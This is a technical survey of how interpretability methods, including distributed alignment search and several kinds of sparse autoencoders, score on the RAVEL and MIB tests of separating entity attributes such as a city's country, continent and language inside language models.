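To test whether a swap changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, researchers need entities that each have several attributes the model can correctly predict. *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes five types of such entities.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
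|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Some attributes are more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is a good predictor of its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, though both are numbers in the same format.

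Each type comes with 50 to 150 prompt templates. Attribute prompts, such as "Paris is in the continent of", elicit one attribute. Some are ordinary sentences and others are fragments of JSON, a data format common in training data. Entity prompts, which Huang and colleagues took from Wikipedia, only mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

The dataset has two splits. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates in all three parts. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three parts. If a method has learned "continent" from Paris and Tokyo, the entity split tests it on Nairobi, and the context split tests it on a new sentence about Paris.

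### One swap from Tokyo to Paris

Suppose a method has proposed some part of the activation as the carrier of "continent". The test goes like this:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and save the residual-stream activation at one layer on the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run it on the base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", as far as the same layer, and take the activation on the last token of "Paris".
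3. Rewrite both activations in the method's own units (neurons, latents or rotated coordinates), copy the units chosen for "continent" from Tokyo to Paris, and convert the result back into an activation.
4. Let the model finish. The swap succeeds if the next word is "Asia".
5. Make the same edit on "People in Paris speak". This time the swap succeeds if the model still continues with "French".

Write $E$ for the base entity, $E'$ for the source entity and $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for $E$. Let $x_A$ be a base prompt that calls for $A$, and $y(x_A \leftarrow x')$ the model's answer to it after the swap from source prompt $x'$. With $k$ attributes, the scores for a feature that is supposed to carry $A$ are

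$$\text{Cause} = \Pr\big[y(x_A \leftarrow x') = A_{E'}\big],$$

$$\text{Isolate} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr\big[y(x_B \leftarrow x') = B_E\big],$$

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolate}).$$

The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

The model has to produce one particular answer each time, so damage from a poor reconstruction can lower Cause as well as Isolate.

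Isolate also falls fairly little when a swap changes one attribute it shouldn't. If a country swap always succeeds and always changes the language too, but leaves the other four city attributes unchanged, Isolate is 0.8 and Disentangle is 0.9. If the test covered only country, continent and language, the same feature would score 0.5 and 0.75. Scores from versions of the test with different attribute lists are therefore not directly comparable.

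### What trivial edits earn

An edit that changes nothing gets a Cause of 0 and an Isolate of 1, which average to 0.5. Replacing the model's entire representation of Paris with that of Tokyo gives a Cause of 1 and an Isolate of 0, which also average to 0.5. An edit that makes this full replacement on a random share $p$ of prompts and changes nothing on the rest gets $p$ and $1-p$, with the same average. A score around 0.5 therefore shows no separation between attributes, and the two components are needed to tell which kind of failure produced it.

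In practice, the model's own mistakes lower this floor, because an unedited wrong answer counts against Isolate. For their experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates the model handled best, but it still answered only 94–97% of prompts correctly, depending on the entity type, so changing nothing would score about 0.48. Shared attribute values raise the floor, because if both cities are in Asia, an unchanged "Asia" counts as a successful swap.

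### Masks and subspaces learned from swaps

The supervised methods learn directly from swaps. Each training example consists of a base prompt, a source prompt and the answer the model should give after the swap. That answer comes from a table of facts about the entities, and nobody labels the activations. The language model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only what gets copied.

Differential binary masking chooses neurons. It gives each of the $n$ coordinates of the activation an adjustable number $m_i$ and replaces the activation with

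$$\tilde{x} = (1-s)\odot x_{\text{base}} + s\odot x_{\text{source}}, \qquad s = \sigma(m/T),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the model's answer and $A_{E'}$ (the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the right answer), plus a penalty $\lambda\|m\|_1$ to keep the mask small. Over the course of training the temperature $T$ falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, which pushes every entry of $s$ to nearly 0 or 1. The same procedure works on the latents of a dictionary, and it is then a way of selecting latents.

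Distributed alignment search (DAS) drops the restriction to neurons. It learns $d$ perpendicular unit vectors, the rows of a matrix $W$, and copies only the part of the activation that lies in their span:

$$\tilde{x} = x_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}}).$$

The loss is again cross-entropy against $A_{E'}$. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 vectors in Llama2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations, and 512 or 2,048 worked best for most attributes.

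Suppose Paris has the activation $(5, 0)$, Tokyo has $(0, 10)$, and the model stores the continent along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Paris's component along that direction is 3 and Tokyo's is 8, so DAS adds $5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ to Paris. This gives $(8, 4)$ and leaves the component at right angles to the continent direction unchanged. A binary mask on the two coordinates can only produce $(5, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(5, 10)$ or $(0, 10)$. The first is Paris's original activation, and the other three all change the component at right angles. A rotation can also be inverted exactly, so unlike a dictionary it has no reconstruction error to keep or discard.

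Nothing in either loss discourages side effects. Copying a large subspace that holds the continent, the country and the language would satisfy it perfectly. Huang and colleagues therefore added a term for each of the other attributes, which rewards the model for keeping the old answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(B).$$

This change turns DAS into multi-task DAS and masking into multi-task masking. The loss is a smooth version of the Disentangle score, so multi-task DAS trains directly for what the test measures, though on different entities or templates. A sparse dictionary trains on ordinary text, without information about the attributes. Multi-task DAS therefore shows how much separation supervision can achieve, and a dictionary that scored slightly below it would be doing very well.

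### Why a single difference-of-means vector fits badly

A difference-of-means vector adds the same displacement for every pair of cities, whereas DAS copies the source city's value and so adds a different displacement for each pair. For example, subtracting the mean activation of European cities from that of Asian cities gives a vector that should push Paris towards Asia, but this vector doesn't help when the source is Nairobi, which is in Africa. RAVEL's cities span 6 continents, 158 countries and 159 languages.

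A researcher could compute one mean per value, then add the source value's mean and subtract the base value's mean. This would require knowing the correct value for both cities and having enough training examples of each value to average over. It would fail for verb definitions on the entity split, because each of the 986 verbs has a different definition. The difference between the means for Japanese and French cities would also reflect language and continent, with no Isolate term to remove them.

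A fixed offset can be unreliable even when an attribute has only two values. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined 36 datasets that contrast a behavior with its opposite, and found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the difference-of-means line. Where the groups overlapped or had high internal variation, a single offset was wrong for many examples. No one appears to have published a RAVEL score for a difference-of-means vector, whether fixed or computed per value, so comparing dictionaries with this baseline requires other tests.

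### First results, on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues used Meta's Llama2-7B to compare eight ways of choosing what to copy. Besides the methods above, they included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and an adversarial probe, which finds the subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from recognising the attribute. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

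| Method | Labels used | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | attribute values, to pick components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | attribute values, to pick latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | answers after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task masking | answers after a swap | 53.7 | 53.9 |
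| DAS | answers after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | answers after a swap | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that does nothing scores about 48, and the SAE's average score is no better. Copying the whole activation does worse, probably because one token at one layer doesn't hold all of the model's information about the city, so the swap disrupts the old answers without reliably producing the new ones.

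For cities, the extra loss terms in multi-task DAS raised Isolate from 51.3 to 89.8 on the entity split and cut Cause from 73.0 to 57.1. Multi-task DAS did much worse on verbs, with an Isolate of 90.2 and a Cause of 8.8, for a Disentangle score of 49.5. These scores show that it had learned an intervention that did almost nothing. Because the supervised baseline sometimes performs this poorly, a dictionary's distance from it means little in those cases.

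The SAE's city scores vary greatly by attribute. The selected latents scored 70.0 on Cause and 40.4 on Isolate for country, but 5.0 and 91.8 for language. Feature absorption and feature composition would produce this pattern, but so would selecting too many latents for one attribute and too few for another. Huang and colleagues found that, for all their methods, copying a larger share of the units generally raised Cause and lowered Isolate.

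This dictionary was also modest by later standards. It had 16,384 latents and was trained on the standard objective, with an L1 penalty, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, each mentioning an entity from the training set. A linear probe then selected latents by how well they predicted the attribute, not by how well they changed it. The swap also left out the reconstruction error. Any of these choices could cause a low score, so the SAE row is weak evidence about the objective. Later tests on GPT-2 and Gemma dictionaries replaced the probe with a trained mask.

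### Pairs that no method separated

None of the supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. A feature trained to change one attribute in either pair also changed the other, even when the multi-task loss penalised this directly. Under plain DAS, a feature for almost any city attribute also changed continent and time zone. Multi-task DAS largely prevented this, and could also separate language from continent.

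The same pairs of attributes stayed entangled across five methods with different losses, which suggests that the cause lies more in the model than in the methods. If Llama2-7B computes a city's language partly from its country, no choice of directions at that point in the network can change one without changing the other. Separation also depends on the layer. For the country feature of multi-task DAS, the Isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. A dictionary trained at the wrong layer could therefore score badly whatever its objective.

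### HyperDAS and the choice of token

DAS needs a person to decide which token to edit, and for a name of several tokens the last one may not be the best. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to decide. It reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the target model's internal states on both prompts. It then picks which token to copy from and which to copy to, and tilts a learned subspace to suit the attribute. If $v$ is a vector that it computes for the attribute, the tilt is the reflection

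$$H = I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v},$$

which keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular.

On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS, but used about 2.4 times the computation. For cities, it raised the Cause score from 55.8 to 70.8 and the Isolate score from 77.9 to 93.9. The 76.0 can't be compared with the 60.1 and 65.6 on Llama2-7B because the models differ.

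With this much freedom, the second network could raise the score without isolating the target attribute. If its input showed which attribute the base prompt is about, it could swap every attribute at once, but only when the prompt is about the target attribute, and so score well on both Cause and Isolate. Sun and colleagues therefore removed that part of the prompt from the network's input.

They also trained a symmetric version, which must read and write an attribute in the same place. This should work if the model keeps each attribute in one place, but for three-token city names the unrestricted version usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before. Requiring symmetry lowered the average score to 76.9, about the same as multi-task DAS, but the effect differed between cities and verbs. For cities, the symmetric version scored about 84, slightly more than the unrestricted one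 and far above the 67 of multi-task DAS. For verbs, the score fell from 96 to 63, below the 77 of multi-task DAS. The gain over multi-task DAS therefore looks sound for cities, but for verbs it depends on reading and writing in different places.

One symmetric network trained on all five entity types together is another example of a method scoring about 50 while rarely changing the target attribute. On Nobel laureates, its Cause score was 2.0 and its Isolate score was 98.8, which average to 50.4.

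### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised and unsupervised methods under one protocol and includes a smaller version of RAVEL. This version covers only cities and three of their attributes (country, continent and language), and it is run on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the base prompts test the attribute that the swap targets, and half test another attribute. The score is the share of correct answers, so changing the target attribute and preserving the others count equally, as they do in the Disentangle score. Mueller and colleagues take their dictionaries from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and train a mask to select the latents. They apply the same kind of mask to principal components and to plain neurons.

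*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) later added a control, a random subspace with as many dimensions as DAS used. Each cell in the table gives the average over layers, then the value for the best layer, both in percent.

| What the swap copies | Gemma continent | Gemma country | Gemma language | Llama continent | Llama country | Llama language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
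| Random subspace | 61 / 62 | 50 / 51 | 55 / 55 | 62 / 62 | 51 / 51 | 56 / 57 |
| Whole activation | 48 / 62 | 49 / 57 | 45 / 56 | 53 / 62 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 57 |
| Principal components | 63 / 70 | 47 / 53 | 50 / 56 | 62 / 74 | 48 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
| SAE latents | 64 / 72 | 49 / 56 | 53 / 59 | 64 / 72 | 50 / 57 | 55 / 57 |
| Neurons | 66 / 71 | 53 / 65 | 54 / 58 | 68 / 80 | 53 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| DAS subspace | 75 / 85 | 57 / 67 | 62 / 70 | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 |

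The floor for continent is 62, well above 50, probably because some pairs of cities share a continent. If a random swap does nothing, it gets all of the preservation prompts right, plus the change prompts on which the two cities agree. A score of 62 would mean that about a quarter of the pairs share a continent, which is plausible with only six continents.

The SAEs do poorly against this baseline. Averaged over layers, they score within 3 points of the random subspace in every column. At their best layer on Gemma, they gain 10 of the 23 points between the random subspace and DAS for continent, 5 of 16 for country and 4 of 15 for language. On Llama, they gain 10 of 21, 6 of 13 and none of 13. Neurons do at least as well as the SAEs in most columns, and the SAEs lead by only one point in the other two. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons as units for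 this purpose.

A one-point difference is well within measurement noise. The test set has 1,000 examples, so a score near 60 has a standard error of at least 1.5 points. Picking the best of a few dozen layers also biases the score upward somewhat, unless the subspace has no effect at any layer.

### Supervised and unsupervised scores in 2026

Unsupervised training can produce features that score higher than these SAEs under the same protocol. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations as a set of regions, each with its own local directions, and selects among them with the same kind of mask. It builds its features without labels and beats both PCA and the SAEs by 3 to 16 points on the MIB version of RAVEL. It also beats masked neurons in five of six columns. Much of the 3-to-16-point range is too large to attribute to sampling noise.

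Muratore and Mathis tried supervised training without the list of correct answers. A researcher names the possible answers, and the training target for each swap is derived from the unedited model's probabilities for those answers. On RAVEL, this method scored below DAS in all six columns, with best-layer scores of 80, 60 and 64 on Gemma against 85, 67 and 70. The model's probabilities are a poor guide to the correct answer. For continent, the answer with the highest probability was correct on only 43.8% of prompts.

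*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still uses DAS, applying a multi-task version to Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language from its five other attributes. But DAS no longer has the highest scores on MIB. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a variant that passes the rotated coordinates through a non-linear function. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 89 for continent, 79 for country and 79 for language at the best layer, up to 15 points above DAS. They warn that flexible non-linear methods may learn the attribute themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for further controls.

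Linear DAS also has this problem. It can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, even though it is supposed to copy only part of it. Suppose the model's preference for the new answer is the first coordinate minus the second, the base activation is $(0, 0)$ and the source is $(3, 2)$. Copying both coordinates raises the preference by 1, while copying only the first raises it by 3. Training for the right answer favours the second edit, although the model's preference is only 0 on the base prompt and 1 on the source prompt.

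*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found such excess effects at many points in the networks it tested. At 8,800 of 16,489 of them, DAS also produced the target answer significantly more often than swapping the whole activation at the same point, with a median accuracy of 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for the full swap. The tasks were not from RAVEL, whose Isolate score would penalise some overshooting. Still, part of the gap between a dictionary and DAS may arise because supervised training can push the model towards an answer, and changing the dictionary's objective should not be expected to close that part.

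## RAVEL scores of released GPT-2 dictionaries, including end-to-end ones

Huang and colleagues tested only one dictionary on Llama2-7B. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) compared four dictionaries that other groups had released for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They selected latents with a trained mask instead of a probe. OpenAI's dictionary is a TopK SAE, and Joseph Bloom's is a standard SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The other two are the end-to-end dictionaries of Braun and colleagues, which were trained to preserve the model's output. One of these was also trained to match the activations in later layers.

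### Forty cities and two attributes

GPT-2 small is weak at geography, so every prompt began with five solved examples, such as Toronto paired with Canada. Chaudhary and Geiger kept only the 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew and whose names are a single token. Pairing each city with every city, including itself, gives 1,600 swaps aimed at the country and 1,600 aimed at the continent. They used 70% of the swaps for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The same cities appear in all three parts, to give the dictionaries the best chance.

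For each dictionary, they trained one mask to change the country and keep the continent, and another to do the reverse. The same kind of mask on plain neurons was the baseline, and DAS was the ceiling. The table gives percentages for country swaps, so "country" is the Cause score and "continent" is the Isolate score.

| What the swap copies | Layer 1: country | Layer 1: continent | Layer 1: Disentangle | Layer 5: country | Layer 5: continent | Layer 5: Disentangle |
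|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| DAS subspace | 94 | 93 | 94 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
| OpenAI TopK | 95 | 51 | 73 | 88 | 53 | 70 |
| Bloom standard | 49 | 36 | 43 | 79 | 48 | 64 |
| End-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| End-to-end with later-layer matching | 86 | 33 | 59 | 66 | 22 | 44 |

Every dictionary did worse on the continent than on the country. At layer 1, the end-to-end dictionaries usually produced the new country but kept the old continent in only a quarter to a third of cases. Bloom's dictionary failed on both attributes at layer 1 but did much better at layer 5. Swaps aimed at the continent gave almost the same Disentangle scores, within 3 points at layer 1 and 5 points at layer 5.

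### The trivial score is higher than 50

The neurons and the OpenAI dictionary seem to partly separate the two attributes, judging by their scores relative to the nominal floor of 50. The end-to-end dictionaries score slightly above that floor at layer 1 and below it at layer 5.

But pairs of cities that share a continent raise the baseline score here too. The 1,600 swaps are all the ordered pairs of 40 cities, and with six continents, at least a sixth of these pairs must share one. Copying everything would therefore score at least 58 on country swaps, as long as the model still answered correctly.

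The neuron results suggest that the real floor is even higher. For country swaps at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, which is close to replacing the whole activation, and the continent was right 46% of the time. For continent swaps, it copied 12%, which is close to doing nothing. The country stayed right 97% of the time, and the continent matched the new city 48% of the time. Trivial edits would produce both continent scores if nearly half of the pairs share a continent, which is plausible because many cities with single-token English names are probably in North America or Europe.

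If so, the floor is about 73, and neither the neurons nor the OpenAI dictionary separates country from continent at all; only DAS does. The end-to-end dictionaries score 14 to 29 points below the floor. Entanglement can't explain this, because a mask over entangled latents could still reach the floor by copying all or none of them, so something else must be damaging the model's answers.

### What reconstruction does to the model's knowledge

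Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the city's activation with its reconstruction, without any swap, and counted how often the model still answered correctly. The squared errors below are for the country prompts.

| Dictionary | Layer 1: squared error | Layer 1: country / continent kept (%) | Layer 5: squared error | Layer 5: country / continent kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TopK | 152 | 95 / 95 | 644 | 88 / 90 |
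| Bloom standard | 551 | 56 / 47 | 937 | 77 / 86 |
| End-to-end | 2,246 | 67 / 35 | 2,383 | 84 / 76 |
| End-to-end with later-layer matching | 2,130 | 1 / 0 | 2,354 | 83 / 61 |

At layer 1, Bloom's dictionary probably scores 43 because it reconstructs these cities badly. Without a swap, its reconstructions keep the country 56% of the time, and its country swaps produce the right country 49% of the time, so the swap itself adds little error.

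At layer 5, the end-to-end dictionaries' plain reconstructions keep the country 83–84% of the time, more often than Bloom's, but only 66% of their country swaps produce the right country. The country stays the same, as it should, in 61% of their continent swaps. The OpenAI and Bloom dictionaries lose no accuracy in either kind of swap. The end-to-end dictionaries' drops are the study's best evidence that end-to-end training itself hurts attribute swaps, although they come from one layer and one attribute. One possible reason is that latents trained to replace a whole activation together work less well when half of them come from another city.

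At layer 1, the reconstruction from the version with later-layer matching keeps the country on only one prompt out of 112, yet that version's country swaps produce the right country 86% of the time. A swap that copied every latent would insert the new city's reconstruction, which, judging by the first result, contains almost no information the model can use to identify the country. It is hard to see how mixing two such reconstructions could give the right answer so often.

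The swaps seem to have left out the reconstruction error, since Bloom's dictionary does about as badly in swaps as in plain reconstruction. Adding the error back would have reconciled the two numbers, because the model would then also have received what the dictionary missed. Braun and colleagues also report that their dictionaries with later-layer matching raise GPT-2's prediction loss at this point by only 0.015 to 0.039, from a base of 3.139. A dictionary that erased what the model knows about a word should raise the loss by more.

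The most likely explanation seems to be a fault in the reconstruction measurement. The paper has other mistakes of this kind. Its summary for layer 1 lists continent errors of 2,576 and 2,318 for the two end-to-end dictionaries, but its appendix lists those values under layer 5. The two end-to-end column headings also appear to be reversed at layer 5, though this hardly matters because their swap scores are almost identical.

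### The evidence in favour of end-to-end training

Chaudhary and Geiger found no evidence that end-to-end training helps separate the two attributes, but they found weak evidence that it helps preserve the model's ability to recall facts. At layer 5, the dictionary with later-layer matching has 2.5 times the squared error of Bloom's and 3.7 times that of OpenAI's, but keeps a comparable share of the country answers.

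Much of that error arises because the reconstructions are too short. Braun and colleagues measured the ratio of each reconstruction's length to that of the original activation, excluding the first token of each text. At the point that Chaudhary and Geiger call layer 5, the average ratio was 0.92 for a standard dictionary, 0.56 with later-layer matching and 0.31 for plain end-to-end training. Even if its direction were exactly right, a reconstruction with 0.31 of the activation's length would have a squared error equal to 48% of the activation's squared length.

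GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer processes them, so a layer can still process a short vector correctly. But each later layer adds an output of normal size to that vector, so the vector's original content becomes a smaller share of the sum. During training, every token's activation went through the dictionary, so later layers received short vectors at every position, whereas in the test only the city's vector was short. The end-to-end dictionaries may therefore do worse in this test than they would if the whole prompt went through them.

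### Differences between the released dictionaries

OpenAI's dictionary differs from the end-to-end ones in both its sparsity mechanism and its objective, so its lead does not show that reconstruction is the better goal. Bloom's dictionary is a closer match because it also uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Plain end-to-end training scores 11 points higher than Bloom's dictionary at layer 1 and 20 points lower at layer 5. Because this difference changes sign between two layers of one model, it is weak evidence for either objective.

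The groups also chose their dictionary widths, training text and sparsity independently. Braun and colleagues used 46,080 latents and OpenWebText, and trained several dictionaries per layer with different L0. Chaudhary and Geiger report that about 3% of the end-to-end latents were active at layer 1. This can't be the share active per token, because 3% of 46,080 is well over 1,000, and the released end-to-end dictionaries at this point in the model have an L0 between 18 and 36. The share probably counts latents that were active anywhere in a batch of prompts, so it doesn't show whether the dictionaries were equally sparse.

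*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the post that announced Bloom's dictionaries, reports in an update that the training step meant to revive latents that have stopped firing had a bug, though the dictionaries were still "quite good". The reconstruction error of Bloom's dictionary on the city prompts also rises to about 850,000 at layer 11, compared with about 5,000 for OpenAI's. A gap this large suggests that the activations used in the test were prepared differently from those the dictionary was trained on. If so, Bloom's dictionary poorly represents the standard objective in this test.

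Braun and colleagues had also released standard dictionaries with the same width, training text and architecture as their end-to-end ones. These would have been a better control, but Chaudhary and Geiger did not test them.

The test set is also small. It has 320 swaps, a fifth of the 1,600, so a score near 50 has a standard error of almost 3 points, and the swaps share the same 40 cities. The 20-point gap between Bloom's and the end-to-end dictionaries is larger than the noise, but the 2-point gap between OpenAI's dictionary and the neurons is well within it. The ceiling set by DAS could also be too high, because 40 activations in 768 dimensions leave DAS plenty of room to fit each city individually, and it was never tested on a new one.

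The five examples come before the city in the prompt, so the activation on the city may already reflect whether the question is about countries or continents. In their later test on Gemma-2-2B, Mueller and colleagues also took source cities from free-form Wikipedia sentences, which don't prompt for an attribute and so produce fewer false positives. There, copying the whole activation failed to separate the attributes, while DAS found some signal in the middle layers.

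Braun and colleagues released dictionaries at only three points, the third of which is layer 9. By that layer, GPT-2 has moved much of its information about the city to other tokens, so even DAS does worse. Plain reconstructions from the end-to-end dictionaries keep 88–95% of the answers there, but this is easier when the model depends less on the city token. At layer 11, every dictionary tested keeps 100% because no later layer uses the city's activation.

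### Adding the output objective to finished dictionaries

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, offers a cleaner comparison. He took dictionaries already trained to reconstruct activations and trained them for another 15 million tokens with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{KL}},$$

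where KL is the output-matching term from the end-to-end loss. Recomputing $\alpha$ on every batch gives the two terms equal size, and keeps their total at the size of the original squared error. An L1 penalty tuned for the first phase therefore still has about the right strength in the second. Unlike the losses of Braun and colleagues, this one asks for a good reconstruction at the dictionary's own layer. Without that term, the output match was about as good but the reconstruction was much worse.

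With 25 million tokens, this fine-tuning reduced the extra prediction loss caused by the dictionary by 20–50%. That matched or beat full end-to-end training, except in the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents. A rank-2 adjustment, which can change the weights in only two independent ways, achieved more than half of the reduction. Most of the damage that a reconstruction does to the model's output therefore seems to come from a simple error, not from a poor choice of concepts.

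Karvonen ran SAEBench on fine-tuned dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and separately on TopK dictionaries trained end to end from scratch. The table shows how their scores differ from those of dictionaries trained only on squared error.

| Change in training | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU dictionary, fine-tuned | substantially higher | lower | lower |
| TopK dictionary, fine-tuned | lower, by a small and inconsistent amount | higher | higher |
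| TopK dictionary, end-to-end from scratch | lower | lower | lower |

The results for ReLU dictionaries make sense given how each test treats the reconstruction error. RAVEL leaves the error out, so better reconstruction can raise the score by itself. SCR and TPP add it back, and the fine-tuned ReLU dictionaries got worse on both. Karvonen suggests that ReLU dictionaries had more to gain because they reconstruct less accurately and because the L1 penalty shrinks their latents. This doesn't explain the results for TopK dictionaries, which changed less and in the opposite direction on all three tests. The TopK dictionaries' gains on SCR and TPP were larger when each dictionary was scored with its best number of zeroed latents instead of a fixed 20.

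Some of the change in scores may come from additional training rather than the new loss. Chanin followed eight dictionaries through ordinary training and found that SCR tended to fall as training went on, especially when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. TPP also fell at those settings but rose with 20 or fewer, and RAVEL's Disentangle score rose throughout. More training of any kind could therefore raise RAVEL and lower SCR, which is the pattern in the fine-tuned ReLU dictionaries. Training a control for 15 million more tokens on squared error alone would separate the effect of the new loss from that of additional training.

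Small differences in score can also come from the random seed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports RAVEL scores for Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that differed only in their seed. In one setting, the five Disentangle scores averaged 0.717 with a standard deviation of 0.009. The difference between two such dictionaries then has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance. Cause and Isolate varied about twice as much, with standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.021. Disentangle is their average, and it would vary this little only if the two tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of roughly −0.6. A different seed could therefore raise Cause and lower Isolate by 0.02 without any change of objective.

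The dictionaries trained from scratch give the most direct comparison of objectives, because they all had the same training data in the same order. The end-to-end ones did notably worse on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and feature absorption, although they matched the model's output about as well as those trained on squared error. Karvonen suspects that the order of the data caused the gap. End-to-end training needs whole passages of text, so neighbouring tokens arrive together and the examples in a batch resemble each other. But the squared-error dictionaries had the same unshuffled data, so this explains the gap only if such data harms end-to-end training more. When he raised the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning, the SAEBench scores hardly changed. Every run also used the same learning rate, which may have suited one loss better than the other.

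This result and the layer-5 results on GPT-2 together make it more likely than not that training end to end from scratch lowers disentanglement scores. Neither study supports the prediction from the losses that such training would raise Isolate when a swap leaves out the error. Karvonen cautions that dictionaries trained this way could be more faithful to the model's computation and still score worse, if that computation is itself entangled. RAVEL can't rule this out for dictionaries, but the DAS scores show that some linear subspace separates country from continent better than any of these dictionaries does.

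### Output-aware training and the effect of single latents

End-to-end training, which optimizes for the model's output, might produce latents with a stronger effect on that output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this with the dictionaries of Braun and colleagues, including the standard ones that Chaudhary and Geiger left out. They moved the activations entering layer 6 along the direction of a randomly chosen latent that was inactive in the passage, and measured the change in next-token probabilities over about 2 million tokens.

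At an L0 of about 30, standard latents had the largest effect, followed by those with later-layer matching and then plain end-to-end latents. The gap between the first two narrowed as the movement grew longer. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the activation space, including parts that real activations rarely reach. They also caution that comparing dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end dictionaries preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0. A weak effect per unit of length doesn't necessarily mean poor steering, because a researcher can increase the strength, but the result is evidence against the idea that end-to-end training finds unusually powerful directions.

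Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss and changed which latents are active. Instead of ranking latents by value alone, as TopK does, their gradient SAE keeps the $K$ latents with the largest

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\left|d_i^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}\right|\right),$$

where $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, and $\beta$ is $10^5$. Suppose one latent has the value 3 and a gradient along its direction of $10^{-5}$, and another has the value 2 and a gradient of $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Their scores are 6 and 10, so the second takes priority although its value is smaller. The decoder then has to rebuild activations from directions that matter to the output. The price is that running the dictionary, and not only training it, requires a backward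 pass through the language model.

Olmo and colleagues added single latent directions to GPT-2 small's activations on arbitrary text and measured how the probability changed for the tokens that each direction points towards most. The average increase was more than five times as large for their dictionary as for a TopK dictionary with the same L0, and other tokens gained less. Human raters found the latents of these two types about equally interpretable, and those of an end-to-end dictionary slightly less so.

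However, the strongest latents in the two dictionaries had similar effects. The gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents failed to affect their tokens. A researcher who already discards ineffective latents before steering, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov did with Gemma dictionaries, might gain much less from the new training. Olmo and colleagues tested only the probabilities of individual tokens and leave open whether the advantage carries over to whole concepts. They did not run RAVEL, SCR or TPP.

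## Dictionaries trained alike except for the objective

The dictionaries released for GPT-2 differed in width, training text and sparsity as well as in objective. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries of seven types under matched conditions. Six of the types (ReLU, P-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) differ only in how they enforce sparsity. The seventh is a nested (Matryoshka) dictionary built on BatchTopK. The suite can therefore be used to isolate the effects of the sparsity mechanism and of nesting, but it contains no end-to-end dictionaries or transcoders.

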